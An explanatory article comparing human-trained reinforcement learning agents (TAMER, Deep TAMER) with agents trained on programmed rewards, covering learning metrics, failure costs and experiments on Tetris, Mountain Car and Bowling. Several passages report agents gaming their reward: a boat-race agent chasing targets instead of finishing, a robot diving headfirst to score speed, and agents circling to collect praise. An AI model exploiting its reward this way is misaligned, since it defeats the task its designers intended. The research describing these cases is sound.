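# Human trainers and conventional reinforcement learning: time to acceptable performance and the cost of mistakes while learning

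## Two ways to train an agent, and how to compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, which is higher when things have gone well. Over many attempts, the agent learns to favour behaviour that brings more reward. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists backgammon, elevator control, helicopter flight and four-legged walking among the successes of reinforcement learning.

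In conventional reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward rule in advance, and nobody gives the agent feedback while it trains. In the other approach, a human trainer watches the agent learn and presses a key for "good" or "bad", suggests the next move, or briefly takes control when things go wrong.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. Some say a human trainer gets the agent to a usable standard sooner and with less damage. Others say a programmed reward costs almost nothing to run, avoids the problem of trainers getting bored, and produces a better agent in the end. Still others would use both. Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Researchers who count the attempts until an agent is usable can reach a different conclusion from those who measure its final performance, even when they compare the same two agents.

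### Trial and error with a programmed reward

A hypothetical robot arm has to set drinking glasses on a shelf. The state at each moment consists of the position of the joints, the position of the glass and the grip on it. The agent can choose actions such as raising the arm a little or opening the gripper, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode begins when the arm picks up a glass and ends when the glass reaches the shelf or the floor. The engineer might set a reward of 1 for a glass left standing on the shelf and 0 for everything else.

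The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) defines it by five components: the states, the actions, a transition function T(s′|s, a) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent typically starts without knowing T or R and learns about them by acting.

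What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives twenty steps from now adds only about 0.12 to the return. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore write in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that γ can be read as an interest rate or as the agent's chance of surviving another step.

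Reward often comes late, which is a large part of the difficulty. Suppose the arm grips the glass badly at step 3 and drops it at step 20. The arm receives a 0 at the end, with no indication that the mistake was at step 3. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes chess as an extreme case, because every move before the last earns 0, however good or bad it is, and only the end of the game brings +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

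Algorithms cope by passing value backwards from the reward to the steps that led there. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step it adjusts the estimate, in the notation of Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

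Here α is the learning rate, r is the reward just received, and "max" picks out the best action a′ available in the next state. If all the estimates start at zero in a twenty-step task with a reward only at the end, the first success changes only the estimate for step 20, because no other step brought a reward. The next success along the same route also changes the estimate for step 19, because the state that follows it now has some value. In this basic version of the algorithm, the arm must succeed twenty times by the same route before its first action gets any credit. Refinements spread credit faster, but they still learn from a reward that comes only at the end.

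The arm also has to succeed a first time. At the start it has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it must explore by trying actions whose results it does not know. A common method, ε-greedy, is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. The agent learns by exploring, but exploring also leads to mistakes such as broken glasses. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will be in service. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of gambling machines. The more pulls a player has left, the more the player loses by settling early on a mediocre machine, and the more machines are worth trying.

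In a simulator, none of these mistakes does any harm. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) contrasts simulated settings, where data are practically unlimited, with real systems, which often have no simulator. On a real system, the agent explores on the same machine that has to do the job, and it must perform reasonably well throughout. Some errors are unacceptable even early in training. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives the example of a robot working among people, which should never injure anyone while it explores.

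### What a person can supply

Knox and Stone call the programmed reward "flawless by definition", because the reward function and the transition function together determine which behaviour is optimal. This is mathematically correct, but in practice a reward function can specify the wrong task. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track, which earned more reward than heading for the finish.

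A human trainer's signals can be wrong, but each one carries more information than a reward in conventional reinforcement learning. How much more depends on the kind of signal. Najar and Chetouani arrange the kinds on a spectrum from exploration, where the agent finds out everything for itself, to control, where the person does nearly all of the task.

Evaluative feedback is the form of human guidance most like a programmed reward. The trainer judges what the agent has just done, with a key press, a "bravo", or a number between −1 and 1. The agent's software can treat such a number exactly like a reward. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two by their source, since a reward function belongs to a particular environment, whereas the feedback comes from an observer.

 

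The same paper points out that the observer only needs to be able to tell a good result from a bad one, not to know how to solve the task.

How fast an agent learns depends more on whether its feedback anticipates consequences than on where the feedback comes from. A trainer who sees the gripper close on the rim of the glass can press "bad" at step 3, without waiting for the crash at step 20. Knox and Stone argue that such a judgement already takes the long-term consequences into account, so the agent doesn't need to work them out from later rewards. TAMER, their framework based on this idea, learns to predict the trainer's judgements and picks the action with the best predicted judgement. The remaining credit assignment problem comes mostly from the trainer's reaction time. The trainer presses the key a moment after the action, so the software must work out which of the last few steps the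 feedback was about.

A "bad" does not show which action would have been good, so the agent still has to try others, though it can stop once one earns approval. Najar and Chetouani describe experiments in which trainers who could give only feedback also used it to encourage the agent's next move. A learner that treats all feedback as a judgment of past actions will misinterpret this encouragement. Performance improved significantly once the trainers had a separate channel for guidance.

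In action advice, an adviser tells the agent what to do before it acts, for example "open the gripper now". A programmed reward only scores the action the agent took, without identifying a better one. Advice therefore reduces the exploration the agent needs, but the adviser has to know the right action and give the advice in time, which is difficult in a fast task. The agent may also be free to ignore the advice.

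With a correction the trainer takes over the controls for a few steps, straightens the glass, and lets the agent resume. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives a formal definition. If ξ is a stretch of the agent's behaviour, a correction is a change Δξ such that

ξ + Δξ > ξ

where ">" means "is better than" in the trainer's judgement. The agent learns that one way is better than another, which is more than a key press conveys, but not that the new way is the best there is. Usage varies here. Najar and Chetouani also count it as corrective feedback when a trainer merely names the right action after the wrong one. For the cost of mistakes the distinction matters a good deal, because a trainer with a hand on the controls may catch the glass, and a trainer who comments afterwards cannot.

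In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task and the agent imitates it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes demonstrations as absolute feedback, in contrast to corrections, and says they almost always cover roughly a whole episode, while a correction covers a few steps. Demonstrations are the hardest kind of feedback for a person to give. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, mention robots with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle, and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. A person who cannot demonstrate such a task may still be able to criticise the agent's attempts.

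### Measures of learning

Most comparisons begin with a learning curve, a plot of the agent's performance P(t) against the amount of training t. The curve is an estimate. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023), for instance, tests the agent after every 1% of training and averages its return over 50 episodes.

Time to threshold is the amount of training that passes before the agent reaches acceptable performance, a level τ that someone has fixed before the experiment as good enough for use. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* takes the first moment at which the curve touches τ. A stricter version also requires the agent to stay there:

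T(τ) = the smallest t such that P(u) ≥ τ for every u ≥ t

The extra condition is useful because an agent with a true success rate of 85% will, by luck, get 45 or more out of 50 right in about one test in five. Under the looser rule, it would soon be wrongly counted as having reached 90%.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues use a closely related measure, the smallest amount of data from which the algorithm can learn a policy above the required level. This is sample complexity defined by a performance threshold. Taylor and Stone treat learning time as a proxy for sample complexity because an agent gets its data only by interacting with the environment. They also note the measure's main weakness, which is that the threshold can be arbitrary and the benefit of a method depends on where it is set. Using a range of thresholds is more representative, but it produces a curve when people would like a single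 number.

For the other measures, let Rᵢ be the reward that the agent collects in episode i, and n the number of episodes in the experiment. Early performance is the average over the first k episodes:

E(k) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

The experimenter chooses k. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) averages over the first 50,000 steps. Some researchers prefer the "jumpstart", the performance before any training on the task, but Taylor and Stone object that this leaves out the learning itself.

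Final performance is the level at which the curve flattens out, which experimenters estimate by averaging over the last m episodes:

F(m) = (Rₙ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + Rₙ) / m

Knox and Stone use the last 100 episodes out of 500. It is hard to know whether the learning curve has flattened by then. A slow learner may appear to have stopped improving when it is only halfway to its final performance, and running the experiment long enough to be sure may be impractical.

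Cumulative reward is the plain sum:

C(n) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Total reward corresponds to the area under the learning curve when the curve records the reward from each training episode, so a bad start counts against the agent. But the result depends on the number of episodes. As Taylor and Stone observe, a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau will overtake a quick one in total reward if the experiment goes on long enough. Percentage comparisons can also mislead. If one agent collects 1,000 units over 500 episodes and another collects 500, the first is ahead by 100%. Adding a bonus of 1 to every episode changes the totals to 1,500 and 1,000, which cuts the lead to 50% even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

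Regret compares the agent with one that acted optimally from the first moment. If B is the expected reward per episode under the best policy, then

Regret(n) = nB − C(n)

on average over runs. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer it to measures of speed, because an algorithm that races towards optimal behaviour may run up unnecessarily large penalties on the way, and a slower one that collects more reward while learning might be the better choice. Regret charges for a mistake whenever it happens.

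*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that no learner can keep regret low in some environments that contain traps. For example, an agent may have to choose between two unmarked doors, one of which opens on a pit it can't escape. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is an arrangement of the doors in which it falls in at least half the time, and after falling in it loses the same amount at every step forever. Trial and error can't help here because the first choice is final, but a person who knows which door is safe can.

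Low regret over a long run is also compatible with an ugly beginning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that algorithms with guarantees on cumulative regret may still perform very poorly while data are scarce, and gives healthcare as a setting where those early decisions weigh heavily on individuals. So it makes sense to count failures directly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues keep a separate tally for each safety constraint j:

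Nⱼ = cⱼ(s₁, a₁) + cⱼ(s₂, a₂) + … + cⱼ(s_T, a_T)

where cⱼ is 1 if the action at that step breaks constraint j and 0 if it does not, and T is the number of steps. Separate tallies prevent a hundred scratched shelves from hiding one injured hand. Failures have a time to threshold of their own as well. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) compares agents by the number of interactions they need to become safe, meaning that their expected cost has come down to the permitted limit.

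### Which clock

All of these measures involve an amount of training, which can be counted in more than one way. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) lists processor instructions, elapsed time, episodes and steps. A comparison that includes a human trainer also has to count the hours that person works.

Episodes are easy to count, but the counts can mislead because episodes differ in length. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car rocks back and forth between two hills until it can climb out, a poor agent takes longer to finish each episode. Twenty of its episodes may contain several times as many environment steps as twenty of a good agent's. In a balancing task, a poor agent's episodes are shorter because a fall ends the episode.

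A faster processor reduces the time it takes to train an agent in simulation, but Knox and colleagues point out that it does not help a robot that acts ten times per second and needs ten thousand samples. The robot still needs about 17 minutes to collect them. Some of the systems Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider make one decision an hour, so collecting ten thousand samples would take more than a year.

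A trainer who has to watch each attempt can only watch at human speed, so an agent that needs very few episodes may still take longer in real time than one that runs through thousands in simulation overnight. Learning curves may also leave out the trainer's hours. Knox and Stone tested learners that started with a model of human feedback from an earlier training session. Their learning curves begin at the first episode after that session, so they omit the time the person spent training.

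Researchers have long asked whether to count such preparation in transfer learning, which reuses what an agent learned on one task to speed up learning another. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes a weak setting, which treats earlier training as a sunk cost, from a strong one, which counts it. Taylor and Stone think that counting it may be more appropriate when a person explicitly guides the agent. This seems plainly right for anyone deciding whether to hire a trainer, because the trainer's hours have not yet been spent.

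### The bill for an invented robot

Failures and hours do not add up until they are in the same unit, and the obvious unit is money:

Total cost = (cost per failure × failures) + (trainer's wage × trainer hours) + computing

The formula leaves out the engineer's time, which can be considerable whether it is spent writing a reward function or building the trainer's interface. It also requires a price for each failure. A broken glass is easier to price than an injury, for which most people would instead set a limit and rule out any method that exceeds it.

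So let two copies of the robot arm learn to shelve glasses. Every figure here is invented. In the first 100 episodes the human-trained agent fails 20 times and takes up 2 hours of a trainer who earns $30 an hour. The conventional agent fails 60 times and needs no trainer. Computing costs the same for both and drops out. The trainer has cost $60 and saved 40 glasses, and

$60 / 40 = $1.50

so the trainer pays off if a failure costs more than $1.50. With cheap tumblers and a robot that sweeps up after itself, it may not. In a simulator a failure costs practically nothing, and the trainer is then $60 spent for no saving, at least on this account.

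The arm will presumably keep working after its first 100 glasses. Suppose the trainer then leaves and both agents settle at once at their final success rates, 85% for the human-trained agent and 99% for the conventional one. The gap is invented, but it is reasonable to worry about this pattern because Knox and Stone report that in their earlier experiments, agents with human trainers did much better at first, and many of the agents learning from reward alone later overtook them. At these rates, the human-trained arm breaks 15 glasses in every 100 and the other breaks 1. The human-trained arm's lead of 40 fewer failures therefore shrinks by 0.14 per episode and is gone after 40 / 0.14, or about 286 more episodes.

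In money the lead disappears sooner, because the trainer's $60 has to come back as well:

| Cost of one failure | Human-trained agent, first 100 episodes | Conventional agent, first 100 episodes | Further episodes until the bills are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $70 | $30 | conventional agent already cheaper |
| $1.50 | $90 | $90 | 0 |
| $5 | $160 | $300 | 200 |
| $100 | $2,060 | $6,000 | about 281 |

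Expensive glasses make a human trainer a better investment over the first hundred episodes, but a much worse one over ten thousand. By then the human-trained agent would have broken about 1,505 glasses and the conventional agent about 159. The better choice therefore depends on the number of episodes as well as the price of a glass.

The comparison also depends on the threshold. If the owner of the shelf accepts 80%, the human-trained arm qualifies and may well do so first, because it averaged 80% over its first hundred glasses while the other arm averaged 40%. But the human-trained arm levels off at 85%, so if the owner requires 90%, its time to threshold is infinite, however few glasses it broke in the first two hours.

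## The claim that human trainers get there sooner

The example of the invented robot arm assumed that it would learn faster with a trainer. The claim that real agents do so comes largely from W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, who tested it in 2008 and 2009 on Tetris and Mountain Car. In 2017 Stone and researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory tested it on an Atari game. The experiments and the conventional agents in them are old, but researchers who train agents with live feedback still build on Knox and Stone's method.

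### Why feedback might save trials

Knox and colleagues start from the problem that trials can be harmful or expensive. An agent that begins with no knowledge often needs hundreds of attempts at a task, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. A robotic car can't practice on a mountain road a thousand times, and an investment program can't learn by losing its firm's capital. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, add that long training wears out a physical robot. Reducing the number of trials is therefore useful, even if it takes up a person's time.

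A trainer who knows how the task tends to go can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. In checkers, a conventional agent may get a reward of 0 until the game ends. A trainer can object to a move immediately because it will lose the game later, even though it loses no piece now. Knox and colleagues conclude that human feedback reflects an action's long-term value more than its immediate result.

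If trainers do judge this way, a key press is close to being a label. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog", and then predicts the answer for new ones. A trainer's feedback similarly labels an agent's moves "good" or "bad". *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) therefore treats learning from a trainer as supervised learning.

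Feedback on individual steps should reduce the number of trials the agent needs. A "bad" from the trainer after the third step changes the agent's estimate for that step during the first attempt, whereas basic Q-learning has to pass credit back from the end of the task over many successful attempts.

The claim depends mainly on the trainer's foresight, which Knox and colleagues offer as a conjecture. Foresight would fail in some tasks. A trainer can't immediately judge a treatment that takes weeks to work, or correct behaviour that happens out of sight, and Knox and Stone leave such tasks to future work. The labels may also shift during training. A trainer may expect more as the agent improves, and no longer reward a move in the fifth game that they labelled "good" in the first, or may get bored and settle for less.

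The argument is also only about speed. Knox and Stone expect the information the trainer provides to limit how well the agent performs, because the agent seeks only the trainer's approval.

### How TAMER works

TAMER is short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It assumes that the trainer's feedback follows some function H(s, a), which scores action a in state s. The agent doesn't know H, so it builds an estimate, Ĥ. In the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments the estimate is a weighted sum:

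Ĥ(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, a number that describes the state and the action. In Tetris, one feature is the number of new holes that a placement leaves beneath the blocks. Each w is a weight, which starts at zero and changes as the agent learns.

At every time step, the software collects h, the feedback since the previous step. If h is not zero, the software compares it with the prediction for the action just taken and adjusts all the weights:

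error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

It then looks at the new state, calculates Ĥ for each available action, and takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose a Tetris agent's first placement makes two new holes and the trainer presses "bad", so h = −1. The agent predicted 0, so the error is −1. If we ignore the other features and set the learning rate α to 0.01, the weight on holes becomes 0.01 × (−1) × 2 = −0.02. The agent now scores a placement with three new holes at −0.06 and a placement with none at 0, so it prefers the second. One key press has changed how it rates hole-making placements in positions it has never seen. Much of TAMER's speed comes from this kind of generalisation, which depends on someone having chosen useful features.

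The new prediction for the original placement is −0.04, nowhere near the trainer's −1. That doesn't matter, because the agent only has to put the actions in the right order. Its choices match the trainer's wishes if, for any two actions a₁ and a₂,

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

When h is zero, the agent skips the update. A conventional agent learns from a reward of 0, but a trainer's silence is ambiguous. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already plays well enough.

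TAMER also doesn't use the random actions that conventional agents use to explore. If the agent keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps pressing "bad" until the action's score falls below another's, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks. It would not be sufficient if the trainer didn't know about a better action, because the agent might settle on one the trainer likes and never try the better one.

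The method is a small modification of conventional reinforcement learning. On the website for their 2009 experiments, Knox and Stone give a recipe for converting Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into TAMER. The main changes are to replace the reward r with the feedback h, set the discount factor γ to 0, and turn off random exploration. With the same changes, the Q-learning rule for a simple table of estimates becomes

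Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [h − Q(s, a)]

This method drops the term for the value of the next state, so the agent no longer plans ahead. It assumes that the trainer has already done so.

The trainer's reaction time matters most in a fast task. Tetris agents make less than one placement per second, which gives a trainer time to judge each one, but a Mountain Car agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assume that each press is about a single step, and they give every recent step a credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, then a step that began t seconds ago and ended u seconds ago gets

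c = ∫ f(x) dx, from u to t

For Mountain Car, the software treats every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts within 0.15 seconds. The step before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The software blends the features of these steps in those proportions and updates the weights as usual. The blend does no harm if the car was accelerating left throughout, but if it changed direction half a second before the press, some of the credit goes to the wrong action.

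### Sixty-six lines by the third game

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall onto a board 10 squares wide and 20 high. A full row disappears, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. The TAMER agent chose where to place each piece by calculating how each possible placement would change 21 features of the board: the heights of the ten columns, the nine height differences between neighbouring columns, the height of the tallest column and the number of holes. Other researchers had already used these features successfully, so the agent started with features known to be useful, but it still had to learn which changes in them were good.

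Nine people trained agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science. None of the nine knew anything about the features or the learning method, but Knox and Stone gave them some coaching, such as advice to hold back praise until the agent did what they wanted and then reward it heavily. Knox and Stone also promised the best trainer a choice of Russian vodka or dinner.

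By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone set this against the published results of four conventional methods:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR (relational reinforcement learning) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
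| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

If 50 lines counts as acceptable performance, the human-trained agents reached it within 3 games, while RRL-KBR took 120 games. The human-trained agents never reached a threshold of 1,000 lines.

Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game and said that they couldn't make the agent any better. But the software may have limited the agent more than the trainers did. In 2008 Knox and Stone suspected the constant learning rate and the simple weighted sum, which may be too crude to represent a trainer's opinions. A later version had 46 features, including the depth of the wells between columns. Knox and Stone (2009) report in *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework* that a good trainer could get five to ten times as many lines from this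 version, though they call the evidence anecdotal. That would be roughly 330 to 660 lines, still well short of policy iteration.

A person can also supervise only so much play in practice. Clearing 586,103 lines takes about 1.5 million pieces, since each line has ten squares and each piece fills four. At one piece per second, a trainer would have to watch a single game for 17 days.

The rival scores in the table came from other researchers' papers, so nobody compared the speeds of the five methods under the same conditions. Some of the rivals update in large batches after many games, which suits a search for the best possible player but puts them at a disadvantage in game 3. The developers of RRL-KBR also had a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but they rejected it because by the fifth game it had forgotten what it learned, and it ended up worse than random play. That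 version would have been a close competitor under a definition of time to threshold that didn't require an agent to keep up its performance.

Knox and Stone's figures for policy iteration are hard to reconcile. Their table puts its peak at 1,500 games, with no learning before game 100, but they write in the text of the same paper that it reaches several thousand lines after about 50 games, starting from hand-set weights already good for about 30 lines. The same table appears unaltered in their 2010 demonstration paper, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*. IFAAMAS (2010), the foundation responsible for the conference proceedings, listed that paper under "Errata" on the conference website because the printed volume had accidentally omitted it, not to mark a correction.

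The result at a threshold of 50 lines still stands. Knox and Stone's own attempts with Sarsa reached only about 30 lines, after hundreds of games. But the claim that TAMER learned "an order of magnitude faster" applies to a low standard of play, and the exact ratio is not very reliable.

### Nineteen trainers and a weak car

Mountain Car allowed a fairer test because Knox and Stone ran both TAMER and the Sarsa agents they compared it with. The Sarsa agents used the same features and the same kind of weighted sum as TAMER. The car loses one point for every time step before it reaches the top of the hill, so its cumulative reward measures how much time it has taken.

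Anyone using Sarsa must choose settings such as the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. Knox and Stone tuned one agent, Sarsa-3, to collect as much reward as possible over three episodes, and another, Sarsa-20, to do the same over twenty. With only three episodes, Sarsa-3 had to learn faster than Sarsa-20.

Nineteen people trained a car three times each, for twenty episodes at a time. On average, their TAMER agents did better than Sarsa-3 throughout. They also did better than Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally well. Over all twenty episodes, the TAMER agents earned more total reward than either. Their advantage over Sarsa-20 came from the start of training, when a conventional agent wastes the most time.

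The average hides large differences between trainers. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed every Sarsa agent, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. Knox and Stone identified the best and worst trainers from the same experiment, so luck probably exaggerates the gap. Even so, the bottom five are about a quarter of the group, so a company that hired one trainer at random would run a real risk of getting worse results than it would from a well-tuned program.

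Programming experience didn't seem to help. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen, or slightly better, though four people are too few to show much. Knowing the task may have mattered more. The written instructions told trainers to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way up, and not to stop training when an agent was merely good enough. A casual observer who hadn't studied the problem and had no reason to be demanding might not do as well.

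The learning curves leave out preparation on both sides. Knox and Stone treated each trainer's first twenty episodes as practice and reported only the second and third runs. In Tetris they discarded two practice runs per trainer. They also left out the tuning of Sarsa, which took fifty or more rounds of adjusting one setting at a time. Even with only one twenty-episode test per round, tuning Sarsa-20 would have taken at least a thousand episodes. On a real car, the practice would cost something, and the tuning would probably cost far more. TAMER also benefited from an engineer's work, since its learning rate and delay window had to be chosen.

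It is unclear how much practice trainers need. Visitors to a 2009 conference exhibition trained the later Tetris agent, and Knox and Stone judged that more than half had it playing well on their first try. But that agent had better features, and the visitors used a handheld remote instead of a keyboard, so the trainers may have contributed little to the improvement.

### Deep TAMER and fifteen minutes of bowling

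Unlike a camera image, Tetris and Mountain Car both came with a short list of useful features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable weights that can learn its own features from raw images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and can curve it once on its way to the pins. A perfect score is 270.

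A network like this usually needs a great deal of data, and a trainer can't press a key millions of times. To reduce the feedback needed, Warnell and colleagues trained the first part of the network before any person was involved, using screens from an agent that played at random. This part learned to compress each input of two game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100, and to reconstruct the screens from those 100. The trainer's feedback then only had to teach a much smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, to use the 100 numbers to predict the trainer's judgement of each of the four possible actions.

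The software also reused the feedback. It stored every judgement and the agent's recent actions in a memory, and kept learning from them between key presses. A trainer gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, at 20 steps per second, while the software drew on its memory every 10 steps. A fifteen-minute session produced around 1,000 judgements, and the agent could learn from each one many times.

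Deep TAMER's treatment of reaction time differs a little from TAMER's. Instead of blending recent steps together, it compares the feedback with its prediction for each one separately:

loss = c × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Again, c is the probability that the trainer meant that step, and training reduces the loss. The delay could be 0.2 to 4 seconds.

Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised training for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. Another nine did the same with the original TAMER. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's average after 15. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did, so a trainer's skill need not limit the agent's.

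The original TAMER learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, probably because a weighted sum of raw pixels can't represent what a trainer likes. Two conventional deep learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, also failed in that time. They are designed to run for days, but more time would not have been enough, since Warnell and colleagues report that several deep reinforcement learning methods of the period scored only 35 to 70 on Bowling even after days of training. Deep TAMER also beat the previous best method for the game, which had learned from human demonstrations.

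In this case, the trainers got an agent to a level that the conventional methods of 2015 and 2016 did not reach. But this was only one game, and those methods were already known to fail at it. Warnell and colleagues tested no others because human training data are hard to collect. The fifteen minutes also exclude the practice sessions and the earlier training on random play. Nine trainers is also a small group. *CREW* (2024), which presents a platform for research on teams of people and AI agents, reports an experiment in which 50 people trained agents in real time, and describes it as the largest of its kind up to then.

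In Bowling, Warnell and colleagues also tried a narrower assumption about the delay in feedback, which Knox and Stone had suggested. It worked less well, probably because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the action that mattered. They were judging the result of the throw, so foresight can't explain all of how quickly the agent learned. Some of that speed may come from the software's assumption that feedback concerns only the last four seconds. That assumption helps in bowling but would work poorly in chess, where a trainer who waited for the result would leave the agent to search the whole game for the mistake.

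### How the argument has aged

Later research has supported some parts of the argument and revised others. Knox returned to the decision to ignore future feedback in his 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*, where he identifies the "positive circuits" problem. Trainers tend to praise more than they criticise, so an agent that adds up all future praise may collect more by going round in circles than by finishing the task, because finishing ends the praise. An agent that ignores future feedback avoids this problem.

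Looking ahead can work under other conditions, however. Knox and Stone (2014) changed simple tasks to continue after the agent reached the goal, which reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. Their new algorithm, VI-TAMER, then learned successfully from people while taking future feedback into account. They also found that agents trained this way learned the task at a higher level. Leaving all the looking ahead to the trainer is therefore sensible for some tasks, but it is not a general rule for learning from human feedback.

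The idea that feedback is a fixed label has less support. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits TAMER and its successors with recognising that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward, but points out that trainers judge an agent relative to its current ability, so they can praise a beginner for an action they would call bad in an expert. Knox and Stone suspected this in 2009 and chose a learning method that could follow changing standards. COACH, a later method, treats feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour.

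Reaction time also remains a problem. *GUIDE* (2024) lists as a weakness of earlier methods that the settings for matching feedback to moments in time need extensive tuning. This makes the approach less appealing, since its appeal is that anyone who can press two keys can use it. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) observes that earlier real-time methods also typically assume a person who stays involved throughout. A TAMER agent can keep performing after its trainer leaves, but it stops improving without new feedback.

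Because the early lead often did not last, Knox and Stone proposed in 2009 to rely on the trainer at first and on a programmed reward for fine-tuning. They tried such combinations the following year, and the results indicated better final performance and more cumulative reward than agents achieved with either source alone.

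## The claim that learning from reward alone is the better bargain

Human trainers quickly got the Tetris agents to a modest standard, but a person had to watch them play. Supporters of a programmed reward have three arguments for doing without that person. An agent that learns from reward can become too good for any trainer to judge. Failures in a simulator do almost no harm, and thousands of them can happen at once. And needing a person to watch every trial limits how long an agent can train and in how many situations. Most of the evidence comes from robotics, where conventional reinforcement learning has become much faster since the first experiments with TAMER.

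### Better than a trainer can judge

An agent that seeks a trainer's approval stops improving once the trainer can't tell good behaviour from better, which may partly explain why the Tetris agents levelled off so early. Fast tasks cause a similar problem. The simulated walking robots described below choose new joint positions 50 times a second, so they make 10 to 30 choices in the 0.2 to 0.6 seconds that Knox and Stone allowed for a trainer's reaction in Mountain Car. A programmed reward scores every choice, while a trainer could judge the stride but hardly the choices within it.

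*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) lists backgammon, Go and plasma control in fusion experiments among the successes of reinforcement learning. It adds that the two games have simulators that reproduce the rules exactly, and that success in complex physical tasks has often depended on experts choosing which parts of the physics to simulate. The games also have an exact reward, because players want to win and the program can tell who has won.

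An exact reward for walking is harder to write. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) first rewarded a four-legged robot for its forward speed as measured from its own body. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because tipping over moved it quickly in the direction it faced. They then measured speed along the ground instead. A human trainer would presumably have pressed "bad" at the first dive.

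Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) had a milder version of the problem in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robots walked at the right speed but often dragged a leg or held their bodies too high or too low. The researchers also judged their robots' behavior, but they did so between training runs, adjusting the reward until the gait was fit for a real machine.

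The argument works best when a task has an exact score and a person can't see the difference between good and excellent play. It is much weaker when people easily recognise a good result but struggle to define it, as with a neatly folded shirt. People can also judge a task better than they perform it, as most of the Bowling trainers did.

### Thousands of falls at once

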